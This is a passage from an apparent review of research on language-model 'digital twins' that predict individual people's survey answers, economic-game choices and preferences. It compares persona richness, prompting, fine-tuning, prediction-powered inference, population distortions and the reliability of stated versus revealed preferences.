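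The accuracy scores from Park and colleagues are consistent with this. They scored both personality and the games by absolute error, which gives partial credit for close answers. Predicting the sample mean for everyone gives an average error of 0.65 points on the five-point personality scale, and twins given the interview and survey reduce it to 0.47. In the games, the same twins do slightly worse than the sample mean. Partial credit therefore doesn't prevent twins from beating the average, and the choice of score cannot explain the conflict.

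Given the same interviews and survey answers as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-4o matched 68.3% of the GSS responses, nine points more than the most common answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-4o, so the newer model accounts for about a third of the 13.5-point advantage. A newer model can't explain GPT-4o's nine-point advantage, because GPT-4o is older than the GPT-4.1 models that did worse than the average answer on Twin-2K-500 and the new studies.

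Newer models did not help on the new studies either, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a lower de-meaned R² than GPT-4.1. But Ahn and colleagues scored no model as recent as Opus 5.5, and the regression shows that those records contain more information that a better model could use.

Familiarity alone does almost nothing to make GSS questions easier to predict, even though they are public, researchers have asked many of them for decades, and a language model has probably seen the results. With only demographic facts, Opus 5.5 beats the most common answer by about one point on the GSS, and the four models that Chen and colleagues tested did no better than their lookup table on other GSS questions.

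A richer persona also makes the twins' averages more accurate. On a typical GSS question, the average answer of demographic twins is 0.31 standard deviations away from people's average, compared with 0.16 for twins with the interview and survey. The twins in the 19 new studies were off by 0.35 even with the full survey record, so any knowledge of individuals had to make up for a larger error before it could add anything to the average answer.

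Stability doesn't separate the two sets of questions well either. People's reactions to the 29 miscellaneous Twin-2K-500 items are about half stable, which would leave plenty to predict if the personas contained the relevant facts.

The evidence is strongest for **the information in the personas**. The interviews that Park and colleagues used as personas contain answers and stories on the same subjects as the GSS questions, but almost nothing about how a person would play the economic games. The advantage disappears in the games, although the people and the model are the same.

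People's survey answers help predict their other answers even without a language model. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on demographics and people's other survey answers. The trees matched 72.6% of GSS responses, 13.3 points more than the most common answer did. For each question, the trees learned from about 840 other people's answers. The ridge regression on Twin-2K-500 had a similar advantage but explained much less than people's own earlier answers would.

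The interview and survey twins also do better on different questions, depending on what each persona covers. Across the 150 GSS questions, the interview twins' advantage over the survey twins tended to be larger when more interview transcripts stated an answer to the question (rank correlation 0.51). Both kinds of twin used the same model and were scored the same way on the same people.

Comparing the 2024 survey twins with the GPT-4o survey twins in the revised study shows roughly how much answers on the same topic help. The 2024 twins had no answers from the same category as the question, and their normalised accuracy of 76% means they matched about 62% of answers. The GPT-4o twins, which did have such answers, matched 64.9%. If the most common answer scores about 59% in both cases, answers on the same topic supplied roughly half of the GPT-4o twins' gain over it. This is only a rough estimate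 because the 2024 test used 100 people and a slightly different set of questions.

This evidence cannot fully separate the effect of which questions are asked from the effect of what information is given, because a fact about someone is only relevant to some questions. Predictions add almost nothing to the average answer on GSS questions with a thin persona, or on questions unrelated to a long record. The policy items in Twin-2K-500 are an intermediate case, since the record is general but happens to include political views.

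Interview twins still lead demographic twins by five points on GSS questions that the transcripts don't clearly answer, so the transcripts' close coverage of some questions isn't the whole explanation. Even if faint clues explain some of that lead, it is the best sign so far that a long account of someone's life can help predict answers to questions it doesn't cover.

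## Do more data, better prompts or training make predictions more individual?

If twins do best when their personas contain information related to the question, one remedy is to give the model more information about each person. Researchers have also tried writing better prompts with the same information and training the model further on people's real answers. More information helps, but much less than the amount added would suggest. Better prompts have improved predictions modestly, mostly on one kind of question. Further training has produced the best twins, but also some of the worst.

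### More information about each person

In the 19 new studies with the Twin-2K-500 panel, Ahn and colleagues measured how much each addition to the persona improved GPT-4.1's predictions. With no information about the person, the predictions had a de-meaned R² of 0.10%, so they explained almost none of the differences between people. Adding 14 demographic facts raised this to 2.19%, about half of the 4.44% reached with the full survey record of hundreds of answers.

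Earlier results from the same studies showed that a gain of this size barely changes accuracy scores. In a separate analysis of Twin-2K-500 twins, Laurent Florès found no gain, with an accuracy of 0.765 when the twins were given demographics and 0.757 when they were given 500 of the person's own answers. *Answering the persona, not the person*, which Florès co-wrote, reports this result and limits it to accuracy because the sample was too small to detect an improvement in correlation. The result is therefore compatible with a small gain in individuality like the one Ahn and colleagues found.

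On the General Social Survey (GSS), an interview helps much more, and part of it is enough for most of the gain. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept about three-quarters of the full interview's gain over always guessing the most common answer. But a random fifth still touches on many subjects, and a real 24-minute interview that covered only someone's childhood would probably do worse.

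Park and colleagues also had a language model reduce each transcript to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's wording. Accuracy fell only to 68.7%, so the twins depend mostly on what people said rather than how they said it. The researchers suggest that once a model has the relevant information on a subject, more detail hardly changes its predictions.

That would explain why selecting information can work well. In the Dutch panel that Jia and colleagues studied, the best results consistently included personas built by retrieval, in which a search picks out parts of the person's record. Even these personas matched too few answers to replace individual respondents.

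A longer description can also make results worse. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), by Steven Wang and colleagues, compared personas that contained only a person's party, a set of common survey fields, or a written summary. With the open model Qwen3.8, the average deviation from the human reference was 20.5 for the common fields and 29.2 for the summary, but with GPT-5.4 the summary worked best. The study was mainly about differences between groups, so a summary that did badly on those might still have improved predictions for individuals.

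Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built twins of people aged 50 or over in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers. With the longer personas, the twins' answers varied more and included more of the wrong answers and "don't knows" that real people give to questions about finance, although the twins still gave too few extreme answers. More variety does not by itself improve individual predictions.

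### When one fact settles the answer

Predictions often vary between people in ways that don't match their real answers, because a model bases its whole answer on one suggestive fact in the persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* calls the general problem over-determination, meaning the persona determines a twin's answers far more strongly than it determines the real person's.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, for example, models predicted how individual Lithuanian employees would answer "I don't like changes" on a scale from 1 to 5. The personas described each employee by age, education, job and similar facts, plus two ratings of the changes at their workplace, one of which was how relevant the changes were to them personally.

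Across 31 models, the predictions had an average correlation of −0.72 with the relevance rating. If someone said the changes had little relevance to them, the models tended to predict that this person disliked change. The 263 real employees' own answers had a correlation of only −0.14 with the rating. The correlation between the predictions and the answers of the people they represented averaged only 0.05 and reached 0.26 for the best model.

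One 29-year-old woman rated the relevance of the changes at 9 out of 10 and answered 4, the strongest dislike in the group. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 2 for her in 19 of 20 runs. A 48-year-old woman rated the relevance at 2 and answered 3, but Gemini predicted 4 or 5 in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 2 in every run for both the 29-year-old and a 46-year-old manager, who also rated the relevance at 9 but answered 1.

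*Answering the persona, not the person* found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as 14,000 twins of people in 28 European countries, each described by 31 facts that included ratings of their personal values. Those facts explain 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the twins' answers, they produced variation equivalent to 62% of people's total variation with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

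A twin's answer has to depend on the persona, since the model has no other information about the person. But the models exaggerate the differences between people and give the facts the wrong weights. A regression trained on other respondents' answers, using the same 31 facts, had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the twins. Personal values account for 37% of what the facts explain in people's answers, but 53% in Gemini's answers and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models often gave the most weight to the fact closest in meaning to the question, such as valuing rules when the question was about obedience.

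Removing the dominant facts did not make the answers more individual. When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts from GPT-5-mini, the persona explained about half as much variation, but the answers became more alike, with the share of twins giving the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. In an earlier test that withheld only the most influential fact, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

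Over-determination helps explain why longer personas improve predictions so little. A new fact can make a prediction more accurate, but the model can also give that fact too much weight.

### Better use of the same information

The regression's higher correlation means that the personas contain information the models don't use. A better prompt might recover some of it, but general instructions have not. The 19 new studies include predictions from 23 combinations of persona, prompt, settings and model, some with instructions to reason step by step. None had a higher de-meaned R² than the plain full persona's 4.44%.

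*Plausible but Not Valid* also reports a test in which six models were told to use the whole scale and answer with the natural variability of a real person. The standard deviation of each twin's answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human figure of 1.19, but the correlations between questions came no closer to the human ones. Adding three real people's complete answers to the prompt made no noticeable difference.

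Reorganising the survey record has worked slightly better. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite each Twin-2K-500 record as a three-part profile of the person's background, how they make decisions and what they value. For 100 people, this raised accuracy on the held-out tasks by 1.3 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.2 points with GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the gain came from the part on values, which includes budgets and attitudes to risk. Letting the model make bolder inferences while writing the profile produced no detectable further gain.

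These gains come largely from the 40 decisions about buying a product, which make up a third of the scored items but only one of the 17 tasks. If every task counts equally, only the gain with GPT-5.4-mini remains statistically significant.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, focused on those purchase decisions. In their method, a language model first reads the product questions and proposes traits that might matter. The method then finds each person's relevant survey answers and tests, for 20 people and 20 products, whether adding them makes predictions more accurate. Two of the six traits passed: restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands. Together they drew on only seven survey questions. Finally, the method writes a rule for when each trait should count. For example, the brand trait applies only if the product is clearly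 mainstream or clearly distinctive.

Deng and colleagues tested this rule on 30 other people and 20 other products, using answers the people had given on two occasions. The table shows the share of yes/no purchase decisions that GPT-5.4-nano predicted correctly.

| Information in the prompt | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Two traits and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |

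Seven relevant answers with a rule therefore gave more accurate predictions than a full record of hundreds of answers. Larger models that had the full record, including GPT-5.4, were not detectably more accurate than the small model with the rule. But people matched their own earlier decisions 85.0% of the time, so the rule closed only about a fifth of the gap between accuracy with the full record and people's own consistency.

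The comparison also has no average-answer baseline. If people split 63 to 37 on a typical product, predicting the majority's choice for everyone would do as well. The method learned from 400 real decisions, so some of the gain may come from a better estimate of how often people buy things in general. Swapping the two traits between people would show how much of the gain comes from differences between individuals.

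A model can also predict an answer correctly from the person's answer to a similarly worded question. Someone who agrees that riding in an automated car would be fun will probably agree that it would be enjoyable. To test how well this works on its own, *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared three language models with a method that uses only text similarity. This method turns each possible answer into a sentence and picks the one closest in meaning to something the person has already said.

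Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl used one survey on automated vehicles and another on light electric vehicles, and revealed 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers. The language models always beat the simple method on automated vehicles. On light electric vehicles, none clearly beat it when 20% of the answers were known, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did at 80%. The researchers note that the data on automated vehicles are public and may have been in the models' training data.

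Even when a model beats the text method, that is not clear evidence that it can predict individuals' answers. The score measures agreement over all the predicted answers, so a model scores higher if it can predict which statements most people agree with, and the text method has no information about that.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models did no better than GPT-4.1 in the 19 new studies, and Jia and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered less than the choice of persona. In the comparison by Steven Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.8 was closer to the human reference than Qwen3.5 when the persona used common survey fields, but further from it with the other two personas.

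The best evidence that newer models help is the 4.5-point gain on the GSS when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-4o in Park and colleagues' best-informed twins. But twins with only five demographic facts gained almost as much, 4.2 points. If Opus 5.5 were mainly better at using personal information, the best-informed twins should have gained clearly more than the others. Much of the gain may instead come from better predictions of how people typically answer, although high accuracy is also harder to improve, which may have limited the best-informed twins' gain.

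### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on four-fifths of their participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested everyone. The table compares the fine-tuned model's results on the GSS with those of prompted models and the researchers' boosted decision trees.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
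|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on demographics | 62.2% | 14% |
| Qwen, interview and survey in the prompt only | 69.0% | 48% |
| Boosted trees, demographics and survey | 72.6% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey in the prompt only | 72.8% | 67% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 79% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.2 points, making it more accurate than a much stronger model. Learning how people typically answer cannot explain this result, because the version trained with only demographics could learn that too, yet it was just 2.9 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The improvement required both the training and the detailed information about each person.

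The same training did not improve individual prediction in the economic games. The fine-tuned models had an average error of 0.24 or 0.25, lower than the 0.28 from predicting the sample mean, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Predicting one typical choice for everyone can give a lower error than predicting the mean when many people choose the same extreme, such as contributing all their money.

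Ahn and colleagues rescored two other fine-tuned twins and found that training had made their predictions less individual. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier survey answers and tested it on the 19 new studies. Its predictions recovered 4.31 percentage points of the variance in people's stable reactions to particular questions (the item-specific part of their answers) before training, and 1.71 points afterwards. Toubia and colleagues had lightly fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on data from 500 people, and the same measure fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points on the Twin-2K-500 tasks.

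Fine-tuning raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which would look like an improvement if only variety were checked. But the extra variation mostly didn't match the actual differences between people, and the gap between the model's average answer and people's average on a typical item grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

Socrates, the fine-tuned model from the SocSci210 project, has two versions, one trained to imitate people's answers and the other trained by direct preference optimisation, the method used for the *PRISM-X* models. Ahn and colleagues compared the de-meaned R² of both versions with that of GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training.

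| Model | 170 studies used in training | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |
| Socrates, imitation | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimisation | 3.65% | 1.83% |

Both versions have a clear advantage on the studies they trained on, though some of it may come from memorizing particular answers. On new studies the advantage disappears, and the version that gained more from training does worse than the untrained model.

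### Learning from other people's answers to the same question

Park and colleagues' Qwen model had trained on about 840 other people's answers to every question it later predicted, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Socrates were tested on questions that were not in their training data. This difference probably explains much of the conflict, because conventional statistical models that train on other people's answers to the same questions also do well. Given similar information about each person, these models predicted better than prompted twins on the Twin-2K-500 panel, the European attitude questions and the GSS.

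The statistical models don't need the meaning of the questions, because they estimate from data how strongly each fact about a person predicts each answer. This avoids the exaggerated weights that cause over-determination. With a language model, those weights are guesses, and there is little information to base them on when the persona and the question are about different subjects.

Training a model on other people's answers is not enough on its own to make its predictions individual. Qwen was trained on other participants' choices in the economic games, where the personas contain little relevant information, and its predictions still did not distinguish between people.

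The result for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini is harder to explain. Ahn and colleagues describe its training data as 500 labelled personas, which probably means that the data included those people's answers to the held-out tasks. If so, the model was trained on the same kind of information as Qwen and still recovered almost nothing. The correlation between its average answers and people's averages also fell, from 0.70 to 0.29. Averages should be the easiest thing to learn from other people's answers, so the training may have been too light or badly suited to the task.

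A twin cannot have this advantage on a question that nobody has answered yet, but it might learn from similar questions. For example, the purchase rule that Deng and colleagues found in one set of people and products improved predictions for another. However, all 40 questions asked whether someone would buy a product at a stated price. Socrates was tested on a much harder task, new experiments on different subjects, and its training brought no clear benefit there.

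## When is individual accuracy needed, and when is a correct average enough?

A company that wants to know what share of its customers would buy a new soap needs only a correct average, even if the twins are wrong about which customers would buy it. A sociologist who asks how widely opinions vary, or whether religious people trust banks less, needs correct distributions and relationships between answers. An assistant that chooses between two replies for Ana has to predict which one Ana would prefer. Twins can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, GPT-4o's simulated PRISM participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost correctly but predicted each person's ranking poorly.

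### Averages from twins alone

An average can be right even if most of the individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But errors that the twins share remain in the average, however many twins there are. In the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' averages were about as far off as those from a survey of five people, or eight if the errors are squared. On the General Social Survey (GSS), the averages from Park and colleagues' best-informed prompted twins were as accurate as those from a survey of 25 people, or 39 if the errors are squared.

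Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested twins on current opinion polls, using Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate members of Pew's American survey panel on nearly 300 questions. In most cases, the simulations began soon after the real surveys closed. Each persona contained demographic facts, 71 answers from an earlier survey and another model's commentary on the person. The percentage of twins giving an answer differed from the percentage of people giving it by 12 points on average. A poll of about 11 people would typically be as far off for an answer that half the population gives.

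The errors were hard to foresee. Approval of President Trump was 46% among the twins and 34% among people, even though years of polling were available. The twins somewhat overestimated how many Americans worried about the cost of healthcare, but greatly underestimated how many worried about the price of electricity. The direction of some errors depended on the model, as GPT-5.1 made the public look too extreme and Opus 4.6 made it look too moderate. A researcher therefore can't remove the errors with a fixed adjustment.

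Twins may also be unnecessary when researchers need only an average. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) notes that researchers generally get more accurate figures by asking a model for a population's percentages directly. Pew built twins anyway because their answers can be broken down by age, party or any other characteristic and still add up to the overall figures.

### Correcting the average with a human sample

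A method called prediction-powered inference combines many twins with a smaller number of real answers. Suppose researchers survey 200 people, and 45% support a policy. Those people's own twins put support at 58%, and the twins of 5,000 other people from the same population put it at 60%. The twins are clearly too favourable, but this affects both twin averages equally. The two-point difference between them suggests that the 200 people happen to be a little less supportive than the population. The researchers can adjust for that:

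estimate = people's average + w × (other people's twins' average − surveyed people's twins' average).

The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the twins. With w = 0 the estimate is the human average of 45%, and with w = 1 it is 47%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the twins' bias cancels because both twin averages estimate the same population figure, which makes their expected difference zero. This holds only if the surveyed people and the others come from the same population.

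The twins can improve the estimate only if they reveal when a sample is unusual, and for that they must tell people apart. If n people answer, N other people have twins, and r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins', the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of

r² ÷ (1 + n/N).

With far more twins than people, the share of variance removed is close to r². A correlation of 0.2, about the average in the 19 new studies, saves 4% of the human answers, so a poll that needed 1,000 people would need 960. A correlation of 0.7 saves 49%. With only as many extra twins as people, both savings halve. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the sample-size formulas in simulations and found that they worked well except with fewer than about 20 human answers. Even perfect twins would save only about two-thirds of the answers to a typical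 opinion question, because their r² equals the question's reliability.

The weight matters because twins with a weak correlation can make an estimate worse. In the 19 new studies, the twins' answers varied 63% as much as people's. Giving such twins full weight would raise the variance of the estimate by about 15%. The best weight would be about 0.3.

### Can twins make up for missing participants?

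*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* applied this method to 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500, using the predictions that Toubia and colleagues had released. In each comparison, two groups saw different versions of a question. Steven Wang and colleagues subtracted each group's average before calculating the correlation, so that differences between the versions would not count as differences between people.

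The correlation was below 0.10 in ten of the 12 comparisons, so even with unlimited twins the saving would be under 1%. The highest correlation was 0.26, which would save 6.7%, but it came from an experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to respond to percentages more than to absolute numbers, in which the twins' average effect pointed in the wrong direction. In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced a well-known finding, with an effect of 0.94 standard deviations that was reasonably close to the human effect of 0.76. However, the correlation was 0.003, so the twins contained practically no information that could replace a participant.

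The researchers then simulated a common problem, a study that recruits only 90% of the people it planned for. They hid a random tenth of the human answers and checked whether twins could restore the lost precision, repeating this 500 times for each comparison. The twins never restored it, because replacing a tenth of the answers requires a correlation of at least 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), and no comparison had a high enough correlation.

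In a smaller study, with 128 people planned and 114 taking part, the proportion dominance twins passed the test in 17.8% of repetitions. Even those passes are doubtful, because the correlation over all the data was too low for the twins to replace 14 people. The passes must have depended on samples in which the correlation happened to look higher. In the repetitions that passed, the twins reduced the variance by 2.9%, but making up for 14 missing people would take a reduction of about 11%.

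Most of these experiments have little to do with the facts in the personas, so Steven Wang and colleagues added a test that should have been easier. It used a survey of 1,056 American partisans about how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, where a person's party is clearly relevant. Of the six models they tried, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, and none reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

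Human answers helped correct the averages. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of the partisan gaps were off by 47 points, but only 3.5 points after a correction based on 500 people's answers. GPT-5.4's error fell from 26 points to 3.7. The two models ended up about equally accurate because most of that accuracy came from the human answers. When researchers also had to estimate how much weight to give the twins from a limited number of human answers, adding the twins often made the result noisier than using the human answers alone.

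These savings don't include the cost of making the twins. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys. A 4% saving on one poll would not cover that, though researchers could use the same twins in many studies.

### Why accurate guesses can distort a population

Twins that give their best guess for each person can be right about more individuals than twins that reproduce the population's spread of answers. In Pew's surveys, 58% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had a favourable view of Israel. With no other information, the best guess for each of them is "favourable", which would be right 58% of the time. Twins that answered "favourable" at random with a probability of 58% would get the group's percentage right, but each would match its own person only 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). Of Pew's Republican twins, 95% were favourable,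 which is close to what best guesses would produce.

Some exaggerations don't improve the individual guesses. The twins' answers implied that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43%. If all you know about someone is that they are a Hispanic adult, the best guess is therefore "no". This stereotype makes both the population estimate and many of the individual predictions wrong.

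Best guesses also remove rare answers. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 47% of the questions had at least one option that no twin chose. This never happened with people. The twins' average was close on abortion, where 62% of twins and 60% of people said it should be legal in all or most cases. But 11% of people said it should be illegal in all cases, and almost no twins did.

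*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the distributions of answers that language models predicted with a demanding baseline. It used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which shoppers said what instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions. For the number of packs, the baseline used the overall distribution of human answers as its prediction for every promotion. It was 0.64 packs away from the real distributions on average, while the best language model was 1.47 packs away. Some models that came close to the human averages did worse than this baseline on the distributions. Several models beat the baseline at predicting which brand people would choose.

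Personas help most in predicting the distribution of answers when people disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models five facts about each respondent and tested them on American and German surveys. The simulated distributions were closer to the real ones on questions with varied answers than on questions where most people agreed. Without personas, they were closer on questions where most people agreed, presumably because a model's default answer is often the majority's. The tests compared only whole distributions, so a model could have produced the right mix of answers while getting individual respondents wrong.

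Drawing each twin's answer at random from its predicted probabilities could restore some of the missing variety, but it would make individual predictions less accurate. Researchers can also use a human sample to correct a distribution, because the share of people who choose each option is itself an average.

### Eight distortions and how far richer personas reduce them

Relationships between answers are harder to get right because twins may predict several answers from the same fact. Suppose two attitudes each correlate at 0.5 with political ideology and are otherwise unrelated. The attitudes then correlate with each other at 0.25, but if twins predict both from ideology alone, the predictions correlate at 1. Each prediction can still be more accurate than giving everyone the average answer.

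Park and colleagues measured this problem and seven others. The table compares twins given only demographic facts with twins given an interview and survey answers. The last column shows how much of the demographic twins' distortion the interview and survey answers remove.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Distortion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in averages (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
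| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variation that a single dimension explains | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
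| Excess profit-seeking in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction is 53.5%. The model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers reached 69.3%, compared with 28% for a version fine-tuned on demographics. Richer information about individuals also made the simulated population more realistic, but even the best-informed prompted twins make American attitudes look much more closely tied to ideology than they are.

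The inflated effects come from five published experiments that the participants also took part in. Effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers, so twins whose answers vary too little can show an inflated effect even if the difference between the averages is correct. A researcher who used the twins to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect size. An experiment needs about 390 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. If the twins inflated that effect 4.9 times, the researcher would calculate that about 17 per group were enough.

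The twins were better at showing which effects were larger. Across the five experiments, effects among the best-informed twins correlated at 0.92 with effects among people. Twins given only a one-paragraph self-description did about as well, so this doesn't seem to require detailed knowledge of individuals. But with only five experiments, the data are compatible with a true correlation as low as 0.2. In one experiment, people showed no reliable effect, but demographic twins showed a significant effect in one direction and survey twins showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

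### Deciding for one person

Suppose an assistant can answer in style A or style B, and 60% of users prefer A. Giving everyone A satisfies 60% of them. Using a predictor that is right for 70% of the users in each group to choose the style satisfies 70%, a gain of ten percentage points. The table shows what happens among 100 users when a larger majority prefers A and the predictor's accuracy stays the same.

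| Users who prefer A | Satisfied if everyone gets A | Satisfied with the predictor | A users wrongly given B | B users wrongly given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 24 | 6 |

The gain falls from 20 points to ten and then to zero. When 80 users prefer A, following the predictor satisfies ten fewer people than giving everyone A, even though the predictor still distinguishes between the two kinds of user. A better predictor would account for the general preference for A, but with this much information it could only match the default. Perfect predictions would add only 20 points.

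Jia and colleagues advise the most caution when using personas to predict individuals, and the most confidence when using them to approximate the overall distribution of answers to questions with few options and a dominant answer. But if most people prefer the same thing, a developer can usually satisfy them without modelling each person. Personalisation can help most where tastes differ, and there the predictor has to be accurate for people with unusual preferences.

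The total number of satisfied users also doesn't show which users the errors affect. If 70 of 100 users prefer A, both policies leave 30 people dissatisfied. When everyone gets A, all 30 are people who prefer B. With the predictor, 9 of them prefer B and 21 prefer A, and those 21 would have been satisfied if everyone had gotten A. The two policies are equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them.

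Errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. In Pew's surveys, the twins' percentages were off by 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and by 15.1 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. These are errors in group percentages, so they don't show how often each person's twin was wrong. The human percentages are less certain for smaller groups, which may explain a little of the racial difference. Still, a company that designed a product for each group from its twins' answers would probably serve some groups worse than others.

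So far, both kinds of mistake have counted equally, but one can be more harmful than the other. If B is a large-print form, a person who needs it and gets A is much worse off than a person who gets large print unnecessarily. When 80 of 100 users prefer A, only 37% of the predictor's "B" predictions are correct. Following those predictions is still worthwhile if wrongly giving someone A is more than 1.7 times as harmful as wrongly giving someone B. To decide, a developer needs to know how likely each prediction is to be right for that person, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show.

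## Does predicting a person's answer show what the person wants?

All the scores so far measure whether a prediction matches the person's answer. That is enough for forecasting a survey, but an assistant choosing a reply for Ana, or a doctor deciding whether to resuscitate her, also needs her answers to be a good guide to what she wants.

Ana's stated preferences are what she says she wants. Her revealed preferences are what she chooses when the choice has consequences for her. Her reflective preferences are what she would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. She might say she wants honest criticism of her writing but keep going back to the assistant that praises it. After some thought, she might decide she wants criticism of her reports but not of her poems. A model could predict any one of these correctly and still be wrong about the others.

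Most twin studies use stated preferences:

| Data | What people did | Kind of preference |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Twin-2K-500 attitudes | Answered questions | Stated |
| Twin-2K-500 purchases | Said whether they would buy a product at a given price | Stated |
| PRISM ratings | Scored responses they had just read | Stated |
| LaMP tags and citations | Tagged films and cited papers for their own purposes | Revealed, in part |
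| Economic games | Made choices that could affect their pay | Revealed, for small sums |
| PRISM-X conversations | Chose which model to write to first, and how much to write | Revealed, but at no cost |

None of these datasets records what people would want after careful thought.

### The same response with different scores

A few people in PRISM happened to rate the same response more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these repeat ratings in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to question reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. They found 136 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Requiring identical prompts left 135 pairs, identical responses 65, and the same model 44.

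In those 44 pairs, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person typed "Hello", got three identical friendly greetings, and scored them 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. As an example of the latter, someone gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four pairs to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

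These cases show that large disagreements happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected pairs that disagreed. They report that the 136 pairs were 20% of all the similar pairs they found. That is hard to reconcile with their average difference of 23.7 points across all similar pairs, since the other 80% should then differ by less than 15 points. The classification is also subjective, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, they had to judge whether anyone could have a real preference about a greeting.

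Some of the 44 pairs may come from a single turn rather than from different occasions. In each later turn, PRISM showed two responses from one model, and these could be identical. In one pair, a person thanked the model for its advice, and both replies were about investing and matched word for word. Such a match is much more likely within one turn than across two separate conversations. If a pair did come from one turn, scoring its identical texts 100 and 50 would be evidence about how people use the slider rather than about tastes that change over time.

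Wording can also affect a person's answers. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. A retest that repeats the original wording would not detect such differences.

### Ratings, bids and behaviour in PRISM-X

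When PRISM participants returned in 2025, Kirk and colleagues measured their preferences in several ways within one session. The explicit measures, such as rankings, ratings and bids for a subscription, agreed on a person's top model about 65% of the time, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Ratings and bids agreed most often, at 72.3%.

People's behaviour matched these measures much less well. The researchers recorded which model each person wrote to first after reading the opening responses, and how much they wrote to each model. These signals agreed with the explicit measures 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four models at random.

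Kirk and colleagues conclude that evaluations should not rely only on what people report. But people's behaviour may also be a poor measure of preference, since they gave up nothing by choosing which model to start with or how much to write to it. They might write more to a model because it misunderstood them, and they might start with whichever model is easiest to reach on the screen.

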